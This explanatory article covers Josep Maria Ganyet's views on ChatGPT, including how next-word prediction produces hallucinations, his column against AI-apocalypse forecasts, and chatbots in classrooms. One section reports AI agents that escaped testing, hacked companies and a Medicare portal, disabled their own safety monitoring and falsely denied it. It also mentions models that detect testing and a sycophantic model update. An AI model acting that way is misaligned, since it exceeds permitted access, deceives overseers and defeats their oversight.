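# Josep Maria Ganyet on ChatGPT and generative AI

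## Who is Josep Maria Ganyet, and how does he explain what ChatGPT does?

Josep Maria Ganyet is a Catalan computer engineer, businessman and commentator who explains technology to the general public. Since late 2022 his subjects have included generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and uses them to produce text, images, sound or video. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The main sources for Ganyet's views on ChatGPT are the slides of a 2023 workshop, an interview about a book he published that year, and four columns in the business daily VIA Empresa from September to November 2026.

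### Career

Ganyet runs Mortensen, a digital communication company, and teaches audiovisual communication at Barcelona's Pompeu Fabra University, according to *Computer engineer*, a biographical page in the city council's magazine, Barcelona Metròpolis. His technical field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. He has worked in this field with IBM, Deutsche Bank and Gotomedia, helped found a professional association for it, and wrote a book on it in 2000. He also collaborates with the Catalan public television channel TV3 and writes for the newspaper La Vanguardia, VIA Empresa, the history magazine Sàpiens and the children's magazine Cavall Fort.

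VIA Empresa calls Josep Maria Ganyet a "digital ethnographer", which describes how he likes to look at technology more than what he trained in. The Càtedra Pompeu Fabra (2025), a university chair, listed him as a computer engineer at its November 2025 conference on language and AI, where he presented Galàxia, a project he helps to promote.

His 2023 book, *La democràcia mor al núvol* ("Democracy dies in the cloud"), is about surveillance by technology companies and states. Ganyet had a personal reason to write it, because he was a target of Catalangate, a spying campaign against Catalan phones that the Canadian research group Citizen Lab exposed. He knows of attempts to break into his phone but doesn't know whether they succeeded.

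### The 2023 slides

On 18 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Ganyet gave a ninety-minute workshop at the University of València for people who teach Catalan at universities abroad. It appears in the conference programme of the Institut Ramon Llull (2023), the public body that promotes Catalan language and culture outside the Catalan-speaking lands. His slides can be dated to this workshop because they have the same title and their latest item, from La Vanguardia, is dated 20 June 2023.

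In *L'impacte de la IA en l'ensenyament i l'aprenentatge del Català*, Ganyet begins the history of AI with Ramon Llull (1232–1315), the Mallorcan philosopher after whom the institute is named. Llull's *Ars* was a method for producing statements by combining concepts. He assigned letters to nine basic concepts, including goodness and greatness, and wrote the letters on paper discs that turn inside one another. Nine letters give 36 pairs, and each pair suggests propositions to work through. Llull suited an audience of Catalan teachers, and he is also a fair technical starting point, because a chatbot also makes new sentences by recombining a fixed stock of elements. However, all pairs on Llull's discs have equal weight and the user chooses among them, whereas a language model is trained to estimate how likely each combination is.

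After Llull, Ganyet turns to the question in Alan Turing's 1950 paper, whether machines can think. Turing thought the question too vague and replaced it with a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ganyet then quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as saying in 1956 that machines will be able to think if people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough to build a machine that simulates it. McCarthy and his colleagues had in fact offered the possibility of such a description as a conjecture to work from. ChatGPT instead learned the regularities of Catalan from examples during training. Nobody wrote down the rules for it, and the engineers who built the model could not list most of the regularities it learned.

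In his slides, Ganyet cites the Catalan researcher Ramon López de Màntaras, who defines AI as the science and engineering of programming computers to do tasks that require intelligence. The slides also define intelligence as the property of an agent that gets closer to its goals through its actions, given what it perceives around it. Ganyet includes more irreverent remarks from two computer scientists. Larry Tesler called intelligence whatever computers cannot do yet, and Jaron Lanier called AI a story that computer scientists invented to get money out of government agencies.

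Ganyet then gives a chronology of products, starting with a 2016 experiment by the researcher Elman Mansimov in turning captions into images. It continues through the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion to the chatbots ChatGPT in 2022 and Bing AI Chat, Bard and Claude in 2023. Alongside these he places two cubist paintings of 1915–16, one by Picasso and one by Diego Rivera, who accused Picasso of copying him. He also links to *Everything Is a Remix*, a video series on how artists borrow from one another. He seems to be arguing that recombination is not unique to computers, which would bring the talk back to Llull.

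Ganyet tried ChatGPT on his own work as soon as it came out. In Catalonia Today's *I trust a lot in European values, I trust little in Spain*, an interview about his book, he recalls typing in the subject of his last chapters and the conclusions he hoped to reach. The resulting texts were "above average" but flat, with no irony and none of the double meanings he likes, and editing them took longer than writing would have. In the same phone interview, he concedes that he could not tell whether the interviewer was a person or ChatGPT behind a synthetic voice. So he would grant ChatGPT something like a pass in Turing's test, even though he found nothing interesting in what it wrote. His trial was limited to one writer, the first public version and a short request. By the following July he was showing teachers how to get better text by adding data, examples and a tone to the question.

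### Next-word prediction

The slide text names these systems without explaining how they work, though a speaker can do that aloud. They work by predicting the next word. The model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, the program chooses one, and the process repeats.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. A very large formula, with billions of adjustable values called parameters, takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A second formula turns each score z into a probability, which is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. T is a setting called temperature, and a low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities,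 adds it to the text and starts again, so a paragraph of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

Suppose a user asks about Arnau Vilaseca, an invented minor poet born in the town of Vic. The text so far is "The Catalan poet Arnau Vilaseca was born in" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only four words can come next.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 2 | 58% | 83% |
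| Girona | 1 | 21% | 11% |
| Vic | 0.5 | 13% | 4% |
| Lleida | 0 | 8% | 2% |

All four words complete a grammatical sentence in the same assured tone. Barcelona is the most likely because so many Catalan writers in the training text came from there, while the few mentions of Vilaseca had little effect. When the program draws at random at temperature T = 1, it gets the birthplace wrong 87 times in 100. Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable but, in this case, raises the error rate to 96 in 100. Such an error is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Once "Barcelona" is in the text, every later prediction builds on it, so a Barcelona school and a Barcelona publisher become likely continuations.

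The scores come from training. In the first and largest stage, the developer runs real text through the model and, at each position, applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For "Vic", at 13%, the penalty is about 2.0, and for "Barcelona", at 58%, it would be about 0.5. The developer's software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The penalty measures only how well the model's predictions fit the text. When many texts repeat an accurate statement, a model that fits them will tend to be accurate too, which is why the same procedure can reliably produce the correct birthplace, Barcelona, for the novelist Mercè Rodoreda.

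### Errors and guessing

To reduce errors, Ganyet recommended a technique he calls a "chain of reasoning" (*cadena de raonaments*), usually called chain of thought in English. The user makes the model work through a series of steps, which should make the answer more factual and easier to follow. The advice was sound for problems that a person could work out on paper, because each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. To multiply 17 × 24, for example, the model can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, and each of these steps is easier to predict than the final answer in one go.

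A model can't, however, work out step by step from a poet's name that the poet was born in Vic if training left no trace of the fact. The best possible answer is then "I don't know", and whether the model gives it depends a good deal on how its developer has trained and graded it. La Nación's *OpenAI difundió un estudio en el que explica por qué su chatbot* reported that in September 2025 OpenAI linked the persistence of hallucinations to evaluations that encourage guessing. School exams can create the same incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A guess with a 13% chance of being right then earns 0.13 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.13 − 0.87 = −0.74 points, so a blank scores better.

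By late 2026 the leading models differed widely on this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and calculates how often a model guessed instead of saying it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because these rates exclude correct answers, a model that fails 30 questions in 100 would give about 18 false answers at a rate of 59% and about one at 4%.

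All four models write their answers token by token, so next-word prediction explains how their fluent answers can be false, but not how often they will be. A warning about "ChatGPT" or "AI" in general hides a more than tenfold difference between products. The figures also show the limits of the 2023 advice. Astra and Opus 5.5 took the test at their maximum effort setting, which allows the longest reasoning, and still guessed on at least half of the questions they could not get right.

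### Is a feed the same machine?

In September 2026, Ganyet made a much bolder technical claim in *Contra l'apocalipsi*, a column against predictions of an AI apocalypse (Ganyet, 2026). He compares the language model with the feed, the stream of posts that a social network selects and orders for each user. According to the column's summary, a feed that chooses what we see and a model that chooses the next word perform "exactly the same operation".

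The two do have a procedure in common. A feed uses records of past behaviour to estimate how a given user will react to each candidate post, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Three years earlier, Ganyet had told Catalonia Today that a network shows people what keeps them there longest, which is often different from what they like most, and so someone who likes kittens gets politics. To use invented numbers, a kitten video with a 40% chance of a click and 20 seconds of viewing per click averages 8 seconds. A political quarrel with a 30% chance of a click and 60 seconds per click averages 18, so a feed that ranks by expected viewing time puts the quarrel first. Neither this calculation nor the choice between Barcelona and Vic takes truth into account, and on that point the comparison is a good one.

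Ganyet was less careful when citing evidence that feeds also change their users. He described a 2014 Facebook experiment in which, he said, 6,400 people saw either positive or negative news and then wrote in the same mood. The study, published that year by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, covered 689,003 users. It found that moods spread, but the effect on what people wrote was tiny.

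The 2026 claim goes too far in saying "exactly". A feed ranks existing posts, whereas a model composes new text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence can take 10^100 forms, and most of the sentences a chatbot produces have never existed before. The objectives also differ. The feed's score estimates what a particular user will do, while the model's score, after the first stage of training, estimates how a text continues, regardless of who is reading.

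Later training changes what the model's scores reflect. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a person or a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the well-graded answers more probable. After a program has graded many mathematical solutions for correctness, a high probability on the next token reflects what tended to lead to right answers as well as what people tend to write. When the grades come from users' approval, however, the model starts to resemble a feed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people, and the company later partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ganyet's comparison fits that episode better than it fits next-word prediction.

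Current chatbots also write out long intermediate reasoning without being told to, and they use tools. When asked where Vilaseca was born, a model can write a search query instead of naming a place. The software around it runs the search and adds the result to the text. With a biography of the poet in front of the question, the probability of "Vic" rises from 13% to near certainty. A feed has no counterpart to this. Chatbots and feeds share only the final step of picking from a scored list, which a chess program also performs, and we can infer very little from that step about what the whole system can do.

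A model that only predicts the next word can still do very hard things, as the mathematics of 2026 showed, and Ganyet does not claim otherwise in the slides or the interview. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof was found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so the model can try again until the proof holds. Most questions, such as where a minor poet was born, have no comparable check.

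## Why does he reject predictions of an AI apocalypse?

No program like Lean can check a prediction that AI will destroy humanity, so readers have to judge it by its evidence and, to some extent, by who makes it. Ganyet considers both in *Contra l'apocalipsi*, his column of 17 September 2026. He opens with "Morirem tots" ("We're all going to die") and says that anyone who tells you this is right, but that the hard part is predicting when and how.

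### The Coxon thread

Ganyet was responding to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon resigned on 8 September and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field and helps to build its own successors. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed to prevent a global race.

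Ganyet says the thread had 153 million views in 36 hours. He says Coxon thinks superintelligence could arrive next year and AI could take control by the end of the decade. The seven posts give no year for superintelligence, and the date in them is for extinction.

Ganyet objects that such a large claim can't rest on impressions in a thread with no data. He cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who discussed in *Cosmos* people who believe that spacemen control our lives. Ganyet paraphrases Sagan as saying that what matters is evidence that survives sceptical examination, not how plausible or welcome a story is or what one or two witnesses say.

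This description of the thread is nearly right. Coxon gave no figures, and the only event he cited was a July attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. His testimony is narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. He had been at Anthropic only four months and left two months before his shares vested, which Ganyet acknowledges. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, though a ban on improving models would hardly raise its value.

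Sagan's rule fits a claim about the present, such as that visitors from space are here, better than it fits a forecast. Waiting for proof of visitors does little harm, but conclusive proof of an AI catastrophe would come too late to be of use. People buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn, though they do need some reason to think the risk justifies the premium. A ban would need a strong reason, because it would mean giving up a lot. Coxon put the burden of proof on the companies, writing that trying to solve safety at racing speed "should require extraordinary confidence" that no better path exists. By Sagan's standard, a company that expects to build superintelligence safely is also making a claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

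### Technoreligion and its schools

Ganyet says we have turned AI into a technoreligion (*tecnoreligió*), a faith with prophets, schisms and an apocalypse, which is why he thinks the comparison with belief in spacemen fits. He had already written about the idea in *La tecnoreligió de la IA* on 26 December 2024. In the 2026 column, he casts Coxon as a minor prophet. The four horsemen are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, "to humanity's misfortune", Elon Musk, who in Ganyet's view has done most to earn the title. Ganyet complains that these four both foretell disasters and bring them, whereas the horsemen in the Book of Revelation only bring them.

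The schism is between effective altruism and effective accelerationism. Effective altruism grew out of moral philosophy at Oxford around 2010. Its followers use evidence and calculation to work out how money or time can do the most good, and they have donated heavily to malaria prevention and animal welfare. Some of them reason that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. This is one reason the movement funds AI safety research. Critics reply that when the stakes are that large, a guessed probability can justify almost anything.

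Effective accelerationism began online in 2022, partly as a retort to effective altruism. Its followers hold that faster technological progress is the best way out of poverty and disease, that delay causes deaths, and that strict rules would leave a few in control of AI. According to Ganyet, they celebrate what effective altruists fear. That fits some of the founders, who declared no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. But people can also want faster AI because they think the danger is small. Ganyet's "Holy Trinity" of accelerationism consists of the investors Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and David Sacks, who is an adviser to President Trump. He says the movement treats Altman as a saint. The religious vocabulary is easy to defend in Thiel's case, since he gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025.

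*Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, is more dismissive of both schools, describing them as thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's old impulses. Ganyet comes close to this view when he calls the AI race a child of capitalism and imperialism. That explanation differs from one based on the schools' beliefs, because if money and power drive the race, it would go on much the same without those beliefs.

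### The race and the research

Ganyet says he has often written that this arms race has nothing to do with AI as a field of research, which he calls multidisciplinary and humanistic by definition. He can therefore oppose the companies without opposing AI. The distinction also fits his history of the subject, which begins with Ramon Llull.

This account oversimplifies the history. The American military paid for much of the early research, and companies now do much of the leading work. The warnings also come from academics as well as the commercial side. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, is among the best-known people giving them.

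The distinction also puts Ganyet closer to Coxon, his minor prophet, than he acknowledges. Coxon attacked the race too, calling it a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the office messaging program. Both men object to a few companies making this choice for everyone, but they disagree about how much there is to fear.

### The dilemma for the laboratory heads

Ganyet makes his sharpest argument by asking the four horsemen why they do it if there really is a non-negligible chance of destroying us, and why they say there is such a chance if there isn't.

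Coxon wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI have not understood what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap, because a company that stops gives the lead to whoever is least worried.

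To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the head of a laboratory believes their laboratory is more careful than its one rival, and estimates the risk of catastrophe as follows.

| | The rival builds | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| We build | 10% | 5% |
| We stop | 15% | 1% |

If the rival is going to build, building too cuts the risk from 15% to 10%. If the rival would stop, stopping too cuts it from 5% to 1%. Someone who believed these figures could build and still warn of the danger without contradiction, since the warning might help bring about an agreement that both will stop. So the dilemma does not prove that the laboratory heads are insincere or confused.

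The reply depends, though, on the risk being higher if the company stays out (15%) than if both build (10%). The rival can draw up the same table with itself as the careful party, and they can't both be right. Joining the race may also make the rival hurry. If that raises the risk with both building from 10% to 20%, staying out becomes the better choice. A company with investors to satisfy is badly placed to judge which figure is correct.

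The conduct of AI companies is a better guide than their leaders' calls for a slowdown. Two days before Ganyet's column, *AISN #81* (Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks, reported such calls from the heads of AI companies. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with backing from Altman, Hassabis and Musk, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The same edition of the newsletter also covered OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published what *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes as a plan to keep building.

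Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. This is roughly what the table recommends, because the rules would bind both Anthropic and its rivals. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that same month and raised more than $81 billion, a record. Ganyet can fairly ask how much of that the company would give up for an agreement.

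His second question may make readers suspect that talk of danger is a way to advertise a powerful product. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. The share sale suggests that warnings of extinction don't frighten investors away. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a statement that is hard to read as advertising. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and in a public reply to Coxon, which Stanciuc quotes, Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

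The dilemma also doesn't apply to people who believe the warnings and act on them, such as Coxon, who left, and Bengio, neither of whom is still building AI. In October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which rejects the idea that careful people should stay at these companies to make the race safer.

### What is on record and what is forecast

Better evidence than Coxon's thread was already available when Ganyet wrote. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked into companies. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had communicated and worked together before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

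More cases emerged after the column, and by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). OpenAI then described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied having done so. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), the company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

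These events meet Sagan's standard for a limited claim, that current agents sometimes break out of the limits their makers set and that the makers can't always say why. Aleix Valls, founder of the company We Artificial, told Esther Ortega in *Regular la IA, una utopia?* (2026) that AI has no will of its own. Even if he is right, an agent can still do damage by pursuing an ordinary task through means that nobody approved.

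Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. No count of incidents yields that figure. To get from a breached data portal to extinction, AI systems would have to become far more capable, pursue aims that people don't want, and defeat every attempt to stop them. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5%. At 20% each, it is 0.8%. Reasonable people can hold either set of numbers, and the incidents are evidence mainly about the second step.

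Hubinger's view is not unusual among specialists. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In a 2022 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI specialists. Both exercises predate the models and incidents of 2026, and the wide spread of estimates is a reason to distrust any single figure, including a reassuring one.

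Security experts consulted by Peter Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Ganyet's demand for evidence leads to the same conclusion, but it doesn't settle whether oversight can keep up. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

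### Does it matter that it sounds like a religion?

A zealot's warning can still be correct. Calling Coxon a prophet describes how he speaks and how people listen to him, but it isn't evidence about whether OpenAI can control its agents. Broad labels for these circles have a similar problem. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, and Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the term is informative at all.

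The comparison does have some bearing on how much weight testimony deserves. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That is far more than Sagan's one or two witnesses. But if many of them took their views from the same friends and blogs, their agreement is weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgements would be. To make that case, Ganyet would need to show how the signatories formed their views, which he doesn't do by listing horsemen and saints.

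Ganyet is more convincing about why the message spread. In his column's summary, he remarks that the machine bringing us the apocalypse, the social media feed, is the same one we are told to fear. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also thinks the thread travelled so far because "fear sells". Unlike Ganyet, Lambert points out that earlier warnings had largely faded unnoticed. He argues that this one spread after a year in which the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made outsiders pay attention.

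Other Catalan writers used religious language in the same weeks but drew different conclusions. The philosopher and theologian Francesc Torralba called technologists "the new messiahs" in Filosofía & co.'s *Francesc Torralba* (2026). The economist Laura Llussà treated the talk of extinction as a distraction from what sort of society people are building with AI in VIA Empresa's *La dogma de la IA i els nous profetes* (2026), published two days after Ganyet's column. She objects to the priority given to the subject, while Ganyet objects to the evidence. Outside testing of models could serve both concerns.

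In *La IA i l'apocalipsi*, Josep Burgaya (2026) is ruder than Ganyet about Musk, whom he calls the most powerful of technology's new feudal lords. He describes the technology itself as a totem that people must worship. But he sees "a part of truth" in the dark vision, because he thinks AI already harms knowledge, work and health and could escape human control. His example of machines deciding without us is algorithmic trading, in which processors buy and sell too fast for anyone to weigh the economic and social consequences.

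## What does he say generative AI changes in education, work and the media?

Ganyet is less gloomy than Burgaya. He uses AI in his own teaching, though he would not leave small children to it.

### Talking to children

In his column *Parlem d'IA a l'aula, però sobretot, parlem* ("Let's talk about AI in the classroom, but above all, let's talk", 3 September 2026), Ganyet discusses an essay by Bill Gates, who wants to keep some jobs for people even when machines can do them. Gates calls these jobs "Human Reserved", after nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to because they would lose too much. His candidates include childcare, education and health care. Ganyet accepts the idea but dislikes the word "reserved", because reservations have not worked out well for Native Americans.

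Ganyet says that nobody knows what would happen if machines educated children, but that research offers clues. He cites a 1995 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley of the University of Kansas, who recorded 42 families for an hour a month over two and a half years. He reports that by the age of four, children of professionals had heard about 45 million words and children of families on welfare about 13 million. The children who had heard more words were also ahead in cognitive development.

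Hart and Risley estimated the 45 million words rather than counting them. They heard roughly 2,150 words an hour in professional homes and 620 in homes on welfare, then multiplied by 100 waking hours a week for four years, or 20,800 hours. The lower figure comes from six families. For a 2017 study, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues made day-long recordings in 329 homes and put the gap between the top and bottom groups at about 4 million words. Families who talk more also tend to have more money and schooling, so a correlation across 42 homes can't show that the words made the difference.

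Ganyet has better evidence for conversation than for word counts. Gilkerson's team used LENA recorders, which Ganyet describes as a kind of pedometer for words. A child wears one all day, and it counts adult words and conversational turns, excluding television. In 2018 Rachel Romeo and colleagues used the same devices with 36 children aged four to six. Those who took more turns had better verbal scores, even after the researchers controlled for family income and the number of words heard.

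He also cites Patricia Kuhl's experiment with nine-month-old American babies. Over twelve short sessions, some heard Mandarin from a person in the room, and others got the same material on DVD or as audio only. Only the babies who heard a live speaker learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English lacks.

Unlike a DVD, a chatbot can respond to a baby. *Skype Me!*, a 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff, found that toddlers learned new verbs from an adult on a live video call but not from a recording of one, which suggests that the response matters more than physical presence. In a 2022 study of 117 children aged three to six, Ying Xu and colleagues had either an adult or a smart speaker read each child a story, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved comprehension, and the speaker's worked about as well as the adult's. Listening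 to one story is very different from being brought up by a machine, but Kuhl's DVD findings are weak evidence against machines that can respond.

### Chatbots in class

Ganyet was quick to introduce chatbots to older learners. He told the Catalan teachers at his 2023 workshop that a good prompt, the text a user gives the model, has six parts: question, instructions, data, examples, format and tone. His word for a prompt is *apunt*, related to *apuntador*, the prompter in a theatre. For example, a teacher who wants ten questions for beginners about a news article would paste in the article and two sample questions, rule out difficult tenses, and ask for a numbered list in a friendly voice. Ganyet added that "L'apunt és la conversa" (the prompt is the conversation), presumably meaning that users should reply and correct instead of looking for one perfect instruction.

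His exercises began with the teacher's own chores, such as drawing up a syllabus and turning it into a timetable. In others, the chatbot read a PDF and generated a test from it, or examined an exam and proposed new questions. Working from a supplied text is sensible because it leaves the model less to guess. In "Rodoreda GPT", the chatbot explains the GDPR, the EU data protection law, in the style of Mercè Rodoreda, and the class analyses the result. Students of Catalan would have to know Rodoreda's style to judge the imitation.

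Many teachers had encountered ChatGPT as a way for students to cheat. In January 2023, Farreras and Bracero (2023) reported in La Vanguardia that a pupil in Girona had produced an article for the school magazine in under a minute, and that the school was moving descriptive writing from homework into class. At Pompeu Fabra, where Ganyet lectures, a piece of AI-written coursework had received a good mark before an anonymous tip alerted the lecturer who had set it.

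By November 2026 Ganyet was recommending a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as the most serious document he had read on AI in teaching. Ganyet (2026) writes in *El MIT agafa la IA per les banyes* ("MIT takes AI by the horns") that the institute's leadership set up a committee in January to review AI use on campus, find innovations in teaching and assessment, and propose a policy. Its members, who included students, professors and library staff, signed the report on 13 August and described it as a call to action.

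The committee found that students used AI often and for everything, and felt anything from gratitude to anguish about it. The teaching staff ranged from enthusiasts to people Ganyet calls AI deniers, who won't use it even to correct spelling. He says the negative effects are serious, but confirms from his own work that AI lets teachers create new ways of learning. He has made an application that explains the camera, starting from the camera obscura, and another for learning Hebrew, based on shabby photocopies of an old course book. He also argues that MIT is worth listening to because of its history in AI, which includes ELIZA, the first chatbot. That history is a reason to read the report, but MIT's achievements in programming don't show that it is right about teaching.

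### What students learn

Trials of chatbots as tutors support part of Ganyet's advice. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. All the classes had the same mathematics lessons, then each class practised with either their books and notes, a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a tutor version of that chatbot. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

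| Practice method | Practice score, compared with books | Exam score, compared with books |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often just asked it for the answer. The tutor version used the same model with a longer prompt, in which teachers supplied the solution and hints and told the program not to give the answer away. In Ganyet's terms, the teachers had added data and instructions, so the trial supports his view that the prompt matters a great deal, provided that the teacher writes it, since a pupil in a hurry has little reason to ask for a hint. Even with the tutor version, pupils did no better in the exam than those who used books.

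Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They taught two physics topics to 194 Harvard students. Each student studied one topic in a well-run class and the other at home with a chatbot tutor. The median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, and most students needed less time. Here too, the teachers had written out the solutions for the model in advance. But the students took the test straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later.

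Both trials took place in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in mathematics. But correct answers still let pupils skip the work, so better models alone won't solve the problem that appeared in Turkey.

Ganyet's camera application is closer to the supervised tutors, since he decides what it explains, but not every teacher can build one. Cuesta García-Romeu (2026), in *IA en las aulas*, shares Ganyet's impatience with talk of civilisational collapse but sees the urgent risks as teacher exhaustion, dependence on commercial platforms and a gradual loss of professional autonomy. A lecturer who makes his own applications gains some autonomy over his materials but still depends on the company whose model he used.

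Assessment is harder to fix. In *Què fem amb la IA a l'escola?*, the Catalan internet consultant Roca (2026) says schools graded only results for so long that they now have to watch the process and don't know how. One way is to talk to students about their work, which fits Ganyet's preference for conversation, but ten minutes each for 100 students takes nearly 17 hours. As early as 2023, Farreras and Bracero noted that universities were worried about the cost of oral checks.

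### Who wrote the White House order?

*Ho ha escrit una IA o una EN?* (Ganyet, 2026), a column published on 1 October 2026, deals with the same difficulty outside the classroom. Two days earlier the White House had published an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and the US administration had begun to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Ganyet admits that before reading the order he gave it to Claude and asked for a detailed, reasoned analysis of whether a language model could have generated it. He says everyone now does this with any text of more than four lines.

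The title asks whether an AI or "an EN" wrote the order. Ganyet is probably playing on *estupidesa natural* (natural stupidity), since natural intelligence would be "IN" in Catalan.

Ganyet lists several signs of machine writing in the order. It opens with a worn formula about America leading a new technological revolution. It then announces "not simply" artificial intelligence "but" a new era, a "not X but Y" construction that he says recurs in text from language models. It also groups things in threes, such as the promise, the potential and the rapidly advancing capabilities. He says the stock verbs "amplify" and "unlock" are also typical of a language he calls *elaelaemaesca*, from the Catalan names of the letters L, L and M.

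He doesn't consider these signs conclusive. The models learned this vocabulary from millions of corporate presentations, he says, so the author could equally be a business school intern. But if a student handed in the same paragraph, he would call the student to his office.

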